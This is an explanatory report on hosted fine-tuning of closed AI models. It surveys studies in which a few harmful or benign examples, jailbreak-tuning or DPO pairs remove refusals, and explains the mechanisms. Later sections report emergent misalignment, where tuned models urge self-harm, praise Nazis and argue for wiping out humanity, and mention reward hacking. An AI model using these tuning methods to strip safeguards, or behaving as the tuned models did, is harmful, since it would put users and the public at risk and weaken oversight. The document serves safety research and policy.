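# Assessing closed AI models under the fine-tuning their providers sell to customers

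## What a customer can change through a hosted fine-tuning service

Fine-tuning is further training of an AI model on a smaller, more specific dataset than the one its developer started with. A language model consists mostly of weights, the billions of numbers that determine what text it produces in reply to a prompt. Its developer sets the weights through long training on general text, then adjusts them so that the model can follow instructions and hold a conversation. Fine-tuning adjusts the finished weights again, usually to make the model better at one narrow job such as sorting insurance claims or writing in a company's house style.

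Anyone with enough computing power can fine-tune a model whose weights are free to download. OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their leading models private, and customers reach those models through an API, a channel over which one program sends requests to another. Some companies sell fine-tuning of these closed models as a hosted service. The customer submits training data, and the provider trains its own model on them, then keeps and runs the resulting weights. The base model is the provider's released model before this training, and the tuned model is the version the training produces. OpenAI opened such a service for GPT-3.5 in August 2023. By April 2024, according to OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024), thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models with it. OpenAI has since begun to wind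 the service down, though Microsoft and Google have sold comparable ones.

Customers pay for fine-tuning mostly to avoid paying for long instructions on every request. A customer can put examples of good answers into the prompt, but prompts have a maximum length, and the customer pays for every token (a word or fragment of a word) each time. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights using these examples, so the customer doesn't have to keep sending them. In a typical case, the job site Indeed tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to write better explanations of why a recommended vacancy might suit someone. OpenAI reports that Indeed cut its prompts by 80% as a result and went from under a million messages a month to roughly 20 million.

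### One job from start to finish

The customer first prepares a file with one example per line, each consisting of a prompt and the answer the model should give. OpenAI's developer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets a minimum of ten examples and suggests starting with fifty. Google Cloud's *Tuning API* recommends at least 100 to 500, while Microsoft recommends hundreds if not thousands and caps the file at 512 MB. OpenAI illustrates the format with harmless data, ten questions about the weather in ten American cities, each paired with a correctly formatted request to a weather program.

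Only the customer chooses what goes into the training file, but the provider can refuse to train on it. Before training its GPT-4 and GPT-4o models, Microsoft checks the data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, if the check finds such material above a set severity, the job fails and the customer is not charged. OpenAI runs a comparable automated screen in its reinforcement fine-tuning service when the customer starts a job, not when the file is uploaded.

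Once the customer has chosen a base model, a training method and a few settings, the training runs on the provider's machines, and the customer can watch a graph of the model's errors. Training can be quick. In OpenAI's sample record for the weather job, the service trains on 1,700 tokens in total and finishes about fifteen minutes after it starts. The service also saves copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and the customer can use one of those if the final version has memorised the examples instead of learning from them. Microsoft's customers can also pause a job partway through and take a checkpoint from it, but only after Microsoft has run its safety evaluation on that copy too.

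After training, the customer tests whether the tuned model does the job better than the base model, normally on examples held back from training, and the provider tests whether the model has become harmful. OpenAI assesses the finished model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm and illicit advice, and blocks deployment if too many test answers fail in any one of them. Microsoft simulates a conversation with the model and blocks the model if the rate of harmful replies exceeds a fixed limit.

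When a fine-tuning job succeeds, the customer receives an identifier for the tuned model, while the weights stay on the provider's servers. The customer puts this identifier into its requests, much as it would with the base model. Microsoft charges by the hour to keep a tuned model deployed, whether or not anyone uses it, and takes down a deployment after fifteen days without a request. This doesn't delete the tuned model, so the customer can deploy it again.

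Either the customer or the provider can end the use of a tuned model. Microsoft promises in *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service* that customers may delete their training data and tuned models at any time, that nobody else may use them, and that it will not train base models on the uploaded data. When a provider retires a base model, it also retires the models tuned from it. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but may do so sooner where safety or compliance requires it.

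### Three training methods and a handful of settings

Supervised fine-tuning is the method in the weather example. The customer supplies the right answers, and training shifts the model's weights to make it more likely to produce them. Microsoft tells most customers to start with this method.

In preference fine-tuning, the customer supplies pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse, and training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. The usual algorithm is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Preference fine-tuning suits qualities that people recognise more easily than they can describe, such as tone.

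Reinforcement fine-tuning needs no example answers. The customer uploads prompts and writes a grader, a procedure that turns any answer into a score. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a loop in which the service samples several answers to each prompt, scores them with the grader and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A grader can be an exact text match, a measure of similarity, a short program or another model that scores the answer. OpenAI's worked example trains a model to fill in security questionnaires about a fictional company. Half the score depends on choosing correctly among "yes", "no" and "needs review", and the other half on GPT-4o's score for the explanation.

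Reinforcement training amplifies good answers that the model already produces occasionally, so unlike supervised training, it cannot teach a task at which the model never succeeds. The model may also find answers that score well without being correct. A supervised training file spells out the behaviour the customer wants, but in a reinforcement job the customer's aim lies partly in the grader, so a reviewer who reads only the prompts can miss it.

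The customer's other settings are few. These are the limits in OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job*, the technical reference for its service:

| Setting | Permitted values | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs (passes through the data) | 1 to 50 | More passes fit the model more closely to the examples |
| Batch size (examples per update of the weights) | 1 to 256 | Larger batches mean fewer and steadier updates |
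| Learning-rate multiplier | any number above 0 | Larger values mean bigger steps |
| Beta (preference fine-tuning only) | above 0, up to 2 | Higher values hold the tuned model closer to its starting point |

The number of updates is roughly the number of examples times the epochs, divided by the batch size. The weather job, with ten examples, ten epochs and a batch size of one, takes 100 updates. A thousand examples at the maximum of 50 epochs and the same batch size would take 50,000. OpenAI lists no upper limit for the learning-rate multiplier, while Microsoft advises customers to try values between 0.02 and 0.2. Both companies let a customer start another job from an already tuned model, so a cap on one job does not by itself cap the total amount of training.

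### Small adapters and full retraining

Updating every weight of a large model for every customer would be expensive. Microsoft uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. A model's weights are stored in large tables of numbers. For a table W, LoRA learns two thin tables, A and B, and the tuned model uses W + BA in place of W. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million numbers. With a rank of 16 (the width of the thin tables), A and B together hold 128,000, under one per cent as many. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* lists adapter size among the settings a customer can choose; OpenAI's reference has no such setting.

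An adapter with only one per cent as many weights as the model can still change the model's behaviour a lot, because it adjusts the weight tables it covers every time the model produces a word. In practice, though, a small adapter limits how much new knowledge a customer can add.

Much deeper retraining is available, but not through a self-service page. Harvey, a company that makes software for lawyers, wanted a model with a thorough knowledge of case law and found that prompting and ordinary fine-tuning weren't enough. OpenAI staff then worked with Harvey to change every step of the training process and added the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of legal material. By OpenAI's account, lawyers preferred the result to GPT-4 97% of the time. The provider's own researchers work on a project like that, while a self-service job may involve no one on the provider's side.

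### Refusal behaviour, and safeguards outside the weights

After its first stage of training, a model has little tendency to refuse anything and simply continues whatever text it is given. Developers add refusal behaviour, the trained tendency to decline harmful requests, later, using much the same methods that they sell to customers. They train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, train it towards answers that people or other models prefer, and reward it for declining when it should and helping when it should. According to Microsoft's *Infuse responsible AI tools and practices in your LLMOps*, some model providers build safety mitigations directly into their models through fine-tuning.

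Refusal behaviour comes from an earlier round of fine-tuning. It depends on the same weights as the model's grammar and its knowledge of tax law, and a customer's fine-tuning job changes what those weights do. Refusal training also seems mostly to change whether the model will give an answer while leaving its ability to give one intact, so later training can undo refusal without teaching the model anything new. Researchers usually measure the loss of refusal behaviour with the harmful-compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers usefully instead of refusing.

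Some customers have good reasons to move this line. Microsoft names content moderation as a task suited to tuning, and a moderation tool that declines to read abusive posts is not useful. Microsoft also recommends preference fine-tuning for making a model safer, so tuning can move the line in either direction.

Some safeguards sit outside the model's weights. These include filters, classifiers (smaller models that sort text into categories) and account controls, which act on a model's inputs, outputs or users. Microsoft filters both the prompt and the model's answer, and returns an error message instead of a reply when either exceeds the threshold for a category such as hate. It also monitors for abuse. Fine-tuning cannot alter these safeguards, because it changes the weights and they are separate programs. They therefore remain in place if a tuned model stops refusing harmful requests.

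Customers can still change some safeguards outside the weights. Microsoft lets them configure the filters that run while the model is in use, but not the thresholds for its checks on training data and tuned models. Those checks apply regardless of the customer's filter settings.

### The comparison with downloadable weights

A provider that runs its own fine-tuning service can see the training data, refuse a job, test the tuned model before anyone uses it, and withdraw it afterwards. It can also keep its filters between the model and the user. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up these powers, because anyone can tune the model with any data on hardware the developer doesn't control and run it without the filters, and the developer can't recall the copies.

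Microsoft offers two fine-tuning options. Under "serverless," customers tune on Microsoft's capacity, with fewer settings to adjust, at prices from $1.70 per million tokens. Under "managed compute," they bring their own virtual machines and get far more control over the training. Only the serverless option includes OpenAI's models.

A provider may not use all its powers. Business customers upload confidential records and expect nobody to read them. Microsoft can inspect a customer's data by machine but has promised to keep very little of what it finds. It runs its safety evaluations in private workspaces and records only whether the model can be deployed. This is sensible for privacy, but it makes patterns across several jobs harder to notice.

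The company running the service may also not have developed the model. Microsoft hosts its AI platforms entirely on its own servers, with no live connection to the companies whose models it offers, and does not share customers' content with them. When a customer fine-tunes GPT-4o there, Microsoft can inspect the training file and refuse the job, but OpenAI, which trained the model and its refusals, never sees the data.

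### Why the provider can foresee the modification

A modification is foreseeable here if the provider could have described that kind of change before any particular customer made it. Hosted fine-tuning meets this test more easily than almost any other way of altering a model, because the provider offers the service, sets the price, publishes the permitted settings, runs the training and keeps the tuned model. A customer choosing from those settings is less likely to surprise the provider than someone who steals a model's weights and retrains them. Who is responsible for the tuned model under EU law is a separate question.

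Providers can foresee some kinds of change without knowing what any given customer will upload. OpenAI could in principle work through the combinations of epochs and batch size in the table above, but nobody could list every possible file of fifty examples. Still, with hundreds of thousands of tuned models, some customers will train on harmful material, either on purpose or because their records happen to contain it, and the companies know this. Microsoft acknowledges that its tuned models bring "increased responsible AI challenges", and when it announced fine-tuning for GPT-4, it said its extra checks were partly meant to stop bad actors from adapting powerful models for malicious ends.

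## How few training examples it takes to remove refusals

In autumn 2023, two months after OpenAI opened fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo, Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed most of the model's refusals with ten training examples, for less than $0.20. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), they used the same API as ordinary customers and trained the model for five epochs on openly harmful examples. They then gave the tuned model 330 other harmful requests, covering 11 kinds of use that OpenAI or Meta prohibits, and had GPT-4 grade each answer from 1 to 5. The share of answers graded 5, the most harmful, rose from 1.8% before tuning to 88.8% after.

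More data added little; fifty examples gave 87.0% and a hundred gave 91.8%. The test requests did not overlap with the training examples, so the model had mostly stopped refusing rather than memorised ten bad answers. The researchers did the same to Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small model whose weights Meta publishes, and its rate went from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples and to about 80% with fifty. They ran that training themselves, so they could count the steps, and ten examples took five updates of the weights.

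They also tried ten examples with no openly harmful content, and the length of training mattered much more with these. GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with none of the test requests before tuning, 7.3% after three epochs, 49.1% after five and 87.3% after ten. OpenAI's checks on training data caught neither set at the time, and the researchers told the company before publishing.

Fine-tuning also removed most refusals from GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. In *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) worked with OpenAI to fine-tune the model on 340 harmful examples. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is one of the methods developers use to train refusals.) A researcher who did not know which model had written each answer judged the replies to 59 new requests. The base model gave useful answers to four of them, including borderline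 ones such as tax advice, and the tuned model to 56, or 94.9%. About 30 examples worked almost as well, though more of the answers then came with a warning. The team estimated the total cost at under $245, with about $63 for training and the rest for preparing the data.

*Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2023) lists fine-tuning on as few as 15 examples among the ways to remove GPT-4's core safeguards. In that experiment, 15 examples mixed into a much larger harmless set taught GPT-4 to spread misinformation about Hillary Clinton when users asked neutral questions about her. This is a serious result, but it concerns a planted bias and is weak evidence about refusals. When the same team submitted openly harmful sets of 10 and 100 examples, OpenAI rejected both. The training that did remove refusals in their tests used harmless data.

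### Newer models and preference tuning

In February 2025, FAR.AI, the Berkeley research non-profit where Pelrine did this work, returned to the question in *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested the strongest model that each of three companies let customers fine-tune: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. They used 100 harmful examples within a larger fine-tuning job for GPT-4o and Claude, and 5,000 for Gemini. Their method, called jailbreak-tuning, makes a model unusually susceptible to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round refusals.

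The scores come from StrongREJECT, a set of 60 harmful requests with an automatic judge. The judge checks whether the model refused and, if it didn't, gives higher scores to more specific and convincing answers. Before tuning, the models refused nearly everything, and the highest score was Gemini's 6%. After tuning, all of them scored above 80%.

The full study, *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, July 2025), added GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and several smaller or older models, and used 100 harmful examples and three epochs. A job on a closed model cost $50 on average and took between one and a half and four hours. For GPT-4.1, the whole process took less than an hour, including ten minutes of a researcher's work. The most effective variant came close to the maximum score on nearly every model. Plain harmful examples were much less effective, with GPT-4o reaching only about 0.35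 out of 1. Several newer models were more vulnerable than older ones. In side experiments on two open models with about eight billion weights each, ten harmful examples were enough to remove almost all refusals.

All these jobs used supervised fine-tuning. Preference fine-tuning needs no more data and costs even less. In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs*, Yoon, Jeung and colleagues (2026) tested all four models that OpenAI listed in April 2026 as supporting this method. They submitted ten harmless pairs, the minimum OpenAI accepts. The figures below show what share of the answers to 300 harmful requests GPT-5 mini judged harmful. The "before" column is calculated from the increases the researchers report.

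| Model | Training cost | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $1.70 | about 12% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 | $1.70 | about 7% | 70% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | $0.30 | about 10% | 55% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | $0.10 | about 6% | 82% |

On open models, which have no minimum number of training examples, Yoon and colleagues found a large effect from a single pair. On Llama-3.1 8B, LoRA gave a higher harmful rate than full retraining, 85% against 63%, so a provider can't count on small adapters to protect refusals.

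Google's newer models have had less attention. In *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on harmless data they had adapted to weaken refusals. Its safety score on one standard set of harmful requests fell from 97% to 52%. The researchers used 1,000 examples only for the open models in the study. They tuned the closed models, which also included Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 nano, on the full dataset from which they had drawn the 1,000.

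The rates in these studies aren't directly comparable because each team chose its own requests and its own judge. They are good evidence that fine-tuning sharply reduces refusals, but poor evidence about which company's model resists it best.

Public testing also appears to lag well behind the newest models. There seem to be no published attempts to remove refusals through a hosted service from GPT-5 or any later OpenAI model, any Claude model after Claude 3 Haiku, or any Gemini model newer than 2.5 Flash-Lite. There also seem to be none that use reinforcement fine-tuning on any closed model. Such tests may exist inside the companies or in places that are hard to find. The gap matters less for models that customers can't tune. The lack of reinforcement fine-tuning tests is more worrying, since OpenAI has sold that service to customers. According to *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026), researchers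 had done too little to compare how different tuning methods affect safety, even on open models.

### Why so little training is enough

The leading explanation is that refusal training mostly changes the first few words of an answer. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. The probability that it gives a harmful answer *h* to a request *x* is therefore a product:

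P(h | x) = P(first token of h | x) × P(rest of h | x, first token)

Developers want the product to be close to zero. Training can get there by shrinking only the first factor, which makes the model very unlikely to open with anything other than "I cannot" or "I apologize" but leaves the second factor unchanged. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) call this shallow safety alignment and look for it in Llama-2 and in Gemma, an open model from Google.

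Llama-2's chat version opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of harmful requests. When the base version, which has had no refusal training, was made to start its answers with a refusal phrase, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to as low as 2.1%. Pretraining already teaches a model to predict that "I cannot" usually leads to a refusal, so refusal training can succeed by teaching the opening alone. When the chat version was given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully 42% of the time. A token-by-token comparison of the base and chat versions showed large differences at the start of a harmful answer and small ones further in.

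Fine-tuning acts on this weak point. Supervised training reduces loss, which for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If refusal training has lowered the probability of a harmful answer's opening token to 0.001, the loss there is about 6.9. A later token that the model already expects with probability 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1. Training therefore changes the opening tokens most, where the refusals are, and later tokens much less. Qi and colleagues saw this effect when they trained Llama-2 on 100 harmful examples. The harmful-answer rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates of the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

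The best evidence that refusals depend mostly on the first few tokens of an answer is an experiment that repeated the same kind of harmful tuning but penalised changes to the first five tokens. The tuned Llama-2 gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% without the penalty. If refusals depended equally on the whole answer, protecting five tokens should not have helped nearly so much.

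However, the researchers studied only small open models. They chose Llama-2 and Gemma as the closest available match to the safety training of leading closed models. Nobody outside OpenAI or Google can run the token-by-token comparison on GPT-4o or Gemini, because it requires a version of the model without safety training. The researchers also trained a version of Llama-2 to return to refusing after a harmful start. It resisted supplied openings almost completely (five-token openings succeeded 2.8% of the time instead of 42%). Harmful fine-tuning could still break it, though in several cases less thoroughly.

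Later work qualifies this finding. Guo and colleagues found the same concentration in the opening tokens when they compared models on harmless tasks, which suggests that it is a general effect of this stage of training, not specific to safety. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that, between the 20th and 100th tokens, training in stages suppressed harmful text about 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training. The concentration therefore seems to come from current training methods, which developers could change. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) presents evidence that models register the harmfulness of their output more and more clearly as an answer goes on, even as they keep writing it. This suggests that the recognition of harm persists through the answer and only the refusal behaviour is concentrated at the start.

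Another explanation is that refusal depends on a pattern inside the model. A model represents each token internally as a long list of numbers, and one pattern in those numbers, called a "refusal direction", seems to control whether it refuses. In earlier work, researchers removed this pattern from a model's weights and reliably disabled its refusals. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) builds on that work and proposes copying the pattern back into models that have lost it. Both explanations could be true, since the pattern might have most of its effect on the opening words of a response. Either would explain why a few training updates are enough to remove refusals.

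Murphy and colleagues at FAR.AI say they don't fully know why jailbreak-tuning is so much stronger than training on the same harmful examples alone.

### Willingness and ability

None of the experiments above taught a model chemistry or hacking that it didn't know. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief by the team that ran the GPT-3.5 test, points out that the tuned model answered requests on subjects the training examples never covered, so it must already have known how to answer them.

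Models mostly keep their abilities after losing their refusals, so they remain useful for misuse. In Zhan and colleagues' test, GPT-4 scored 82.0% before tuning and 81.3% after on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, and lost between two and three points on tests of reasoning and school mathematics. FAR.AI's researchers gave MMLU to four tuned OpenAI models. Three did about as well as before, but GPT-4.1 mini got worse. Yoon and colleagues also report that preference tuning reduced general skill less than the rival methods they tried. Guo and colleagues did not set out to preserve skill, so their Gemini result shows that the model lost its refusals but not how competent it remained.

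The usefulness of the harmful answers is harder to establish. Zhan and colleagues wrote 16 more demanding requests, on subjects such as malware and weapons, and the tuned GPT-4 answered ten of them immediately. It refused the other six at first but answered them after a short conversation designed to make it more agreeable, while the base model kept refusing. Nobody tested whether the instructions worked. StrongREJECT doesn't measure this either, because it grades whether an answer is specific and convincing, and a wrong answer can be both. In one of FAR.AI's February 2025 runs, a tuned version of an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored over 93% and refused only 1.7% of requests. When the researchers read its answers, they found that the training had eliminated the model's reasoning and badly damaged the quality of the answers.

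High compliance figures therefore show that refusals are gone, but they don't measure how dangerous the model is, which depends mainly on what the base model could already do.

### Whether jailbreaks and open models already offer as much

Some people would argue that hosted fine-tuning adds little marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what exists without it, because anyone who wants harmful answers can already try jailbreak prompts on the ordinary model or download an open model and tune it themselves.

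Prompting alone can get many harmful replies from weaker models, so fine-tuning them may add less. Pelrine and colleagues phrased their test requests to invite an answer, and untuned GPT-3.5 gave fully harmful replies to 63.7% of them. Ten harmful training examples raised this to 89.6%, a fairly modest gain. Untuned GPT-4 complied with only 0.8% of the same requests, so the phrasing alone rarely worked on it.

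Tuning clearly beat prompting on newer closed models. Murphy and colleagues tried several of the strongest published jailbreak prompts on untuned models, and the scores stayed below 0.6 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 for the others, while the best jailbreak-tuning reached 0.8 or more. Many jailbreaks also make the answers worse, because the model has to work around odd instructions. The group that invented the tuning method made these comparisons, using a limited set of prompts, and a patient expert who adapted prompts to one model might do better. But a provider can also patch its model against a known jailbreak, and tuning can undo the patch. The prompt used with Qi and colleagues' second set of ten examples got no harmful answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo before tuning.

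How much risk fine-tuning a closed model adds depends on how good open models are. Anyone can strip the refusals from an open model, and FAR.AI did it to DeepSeek's with the same method and about the same score. If an open model can do everything a closed one can, tuning the closed one gives an attacker nothing new, and the attacker would probably prefer a copy that nobody can switch off. But if the closed model is better at some dangerous skill, hosted fine-tuning can give the attacker access to that extra ability. In 2023 closed models were clearly ahead, and Zhan and colleagues got answers from tuned GPT-4 on a weapons question that open models struggled with. The gap is narrower in some fields now, so anyone who dismisses the risk because open models exist has to make that case skill by skill.

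A Stanford HAI brief argues that if customers can tune a closed model, its risks are much closer to those of an open one, and advises policymakers to spend less effort on distinguishing between the two. That seems right about refusals but too strong about the model as a whole, since the provider still runs the tuned version and can filter its output. The FAR.AI researchers thought a simple filter on the models' answers would have stopped the attacks they used in February 2025, and complained that the companies hadn't used one.

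## How ordinary customer tuning changes safety behaviour by accident

Most customers who tune a model do not want to weaken its refusals, but tuning it for a harmless task can still make it more likely to help with harmful requests.

Qi and colleagues tested this in 2023 alongside their deliberate attacks. They removed anything related to safety from Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of general instructions with helpful answers. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on each collection for one epoch, then gave the tuned models the same 330 harmful requests as before. The table shows how often GPT-4 gave their answers the most harmful grade.

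| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because each collection has its own system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the conversation. These increases are much smaller than those from openly harmful training data. But a model tuned on Alpaca from GPT-3.5 Turbo would have answered nearly a third of the harmful requests, and the company that tuned it would have had no particular reason to suspect this. In both models, refusals weakened most on malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning, so a test that skipped those subjects would have understated the damage.

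### Later tests with harmless data

The most careful replication is *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025), from the National Research Council Canada. The team trained two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on the Alpaca and Dolly datasets for five epochs. They ran each job five times, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes chance elements of training. Compliance with harmful requests rose substantially for every combination of model and dataset, but the increase varied between runs. After four epochs on Dolly, the Llama model complied with 73% to 82% of harmful requests, depending on the seed.

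The Llama model also answered the Alpaca and Dolly questions itself and was then trained on its own answers. It lost far less of its safety behaviour than when it was trained on the human-written answers. This suggests that the damage comes mostly from content or style that is new to the model, and much less from training itself.

*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on GSM8K, a set of harmless school maths problems, also substantially reduced safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than training on harmful data did. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) suggests this may happen because harmless tuning disrupts an internal mechanism that steers harmful requests towards a refusal. It also suggests that developers can recover this mechanism.

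Other tests found little or no loss of safety. Fraser and colleagues repeated part of their study on GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, and the tuned models complied with fewer harmful requests than the base model. The researchers took this as a sign that OpenAI had added protections. According to the job log, OpenAI ran a 13-minute safety evaluation, but a check that only passes or blocks a finished model can't make it safer. Either OpenAI did something else during training or use, or this model reacts differently to tuning, and nobody outside the company can tell which. When the tuned models did comply, their answers could be more toxic, and one model produced a threat to kill the user for voting, which the base model never did.

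Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, also found almost no harm from harmless data. They tuned eight open models on 13 flawed datasets and, for 12 of these, ran a control job with the same prompts but good answers, which barely changed the models' behaviour. The training was gentle, with one epoch at a low learning rate, and the control answers were close to what a well-behaved model would say anyway. Harmless tuning therefore often weakens refusals, but how much depends heavily on the model and the job. Public tests of closed models newer than GPT-4o mini, tuned on ordinary data with nothing adapted to weaken refusals, are hard to find.

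### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues reported a stranger side effect in *Emergent Misalignment*, later published in *Nature*. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o for one epoch on 6,000 coding examples. In each example, a user asked for ordinary help with a program, and the answer contained an undisclosed security flaw.

The tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected. It also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, although its training data contained no such answers. It told users to electrocute themselves, praised Nazis, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity.

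To measure this, the researchers asked eight harmless open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, many times each. Another model, the judge, scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (roughly, whether it was decent and harmless) and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, a threshold meant to exclude gibberish. The tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the team had picked those eight questions afterwards because they produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, which is the better estimate of how often a user would get a misaligned answer to an ordinary question.

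In the control conditions, GPT-4o tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, so coding data alone wasn't the cause. A model tuned on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes also gave normal answers on the standard questions. The insecure code seems to have mattered because the assistant was harming a user who hadn't asked for such code. Tuning on number sequences with unpleasant associations, such as 666, produced misalignment only when the questions resembled the training examples.

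A customer could cause this with no bad intent. A software firm might tune a model on its own old code, full of unrecorded security holes, or a clinic might use a file of advice that later turned out to be wrong. But an ordinary file would contain a smaller share of bad examples than the researchers' dataset.

### Which models are susceptible

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then tested for it in 12 open models. They trained the models on insecure code, with secure code as a control, using two random seeds. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned on both seeds. Both have more than 200 billion weights, and across all 13 models the effect tended to grow with size (correlation 0.67). In one small model, GPT-OSS-20B, the version trained on insecure code scored as better behaved than the version trained on secure code.

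Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size. Their score measures how much of the remaining room for bad behaviour the tuning used up:

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A model scores 0.5 if its rate of deceptive answers rises from 50% to 75%, or from zero to 50%. Averaged over eight kinds of misbehaviour and all 13 datasets, scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, which had also lost some general ability. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.306. The largest of these models has 70 billion weights, so the results can't rule out a threshold at 200 billion. After tuning on insecure code, the models gave no misaligned answers to the original eight questions, which fits Schreiber and Goldstein's result.

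The two newest models, Qwen3.8 and Gemma-4-31B, changed least, but this may not mean that newer models resist the effect. The researchers suspect that their adapters reached too little of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture to change it much, and Gemma-4-31B still became considerably more deceptive.

The kind of flawed data matters at least as much as the model. When Schreiber and Goldstein switched from insecure code to reckless medical advice, all 12 models they tuned became misaligned, although their test questions about safety and harm overlapped with that training. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) cites earlier work by Turner and colleagues in which insecure code caused misalignment only in the versions of Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 built for programming. Insecure code, the best-known trigger, therefore seems to be a weak one in small models.

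### What happens inside the model

The best-supported explanation involves personas. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of people, including villains, from text by and about them. Narrow training on bad answers may make it more likely to imitate villains, because a villain would plausibly write such answers.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, used sparse autoencoders to compare models before and after tuning. These tools break a model's internal activity into separate patterns, or features. The study found several features linked to misaligned personas. One, called a toxic persona, controlled emergent misalignment most strongly and could predict whether a model would show it.

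Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did something similar in four open models. Turning up individual features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting them in misaligned models brought the rate back almost to normal. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the team changed the features directly. When they searched a million web documents for text related to these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

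Cleaning up pretraining data may not prevent the problem. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models whose pretraining text differed in what it said about AI. Some behaved much better than others before fine-tuning, but all four became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three narrow datasets. This result is compatible with the persona explanation, because villains are common in text that has nothing to do with AI.

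Schreiber and Goldstein describe emergent misalignment as a product of overtraining, because the models in their experiments mostly learned the coding task first and became misaligned later. Models that started out better behaved also deteriorated more, which looks more like erosion of existing safety training than models taking on a new character. But Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment in models that had never had safety training, so erosion can't fully explain it.

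### Reward-based tuning

Wang and colleagues found emergent misalignment after reinforcement learning on reasoning models as well as after supervised training. This matters for customers who write their own graders, because a careless grader rewards answers that score well without doing the job, known as reward hacking. Domingues and colleagues cite two 2025 studies that traced broad misalignment to reward hacking, one on harmless tasks and the other in a developer's production training. There seems to be no published test of this risk in a customer's job on a hosted reinforcement learning service, where the provider's limits on graders and settings might reduce it.

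### Doubts about the measurements

Almost every figure for emergent misalignment depends on a model acting as judge, and small changes to the judging can alter the result. When Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored the same answers with different judges and slightly different rules at the cut-off, the share of misaligned answers ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) counts any answer scoring below 50 as misaligned, while most studies use 30, so its rates will look higher for the same behaviour.

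Gupta and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B on harmless but odd material, including unpopular tastes in art, and got misaligned answers in 4.5% to 5.9% of cases. A rate of 6% after flawed training is therefore weak evidence of an effect specific to the flaws unless the study has a matched control, as the one by Betley's team did. A model tuned on risky financial advice will also naturally give risky advice about making money quickly, and a careful test excludes such answers because they reflect the task the model learned.

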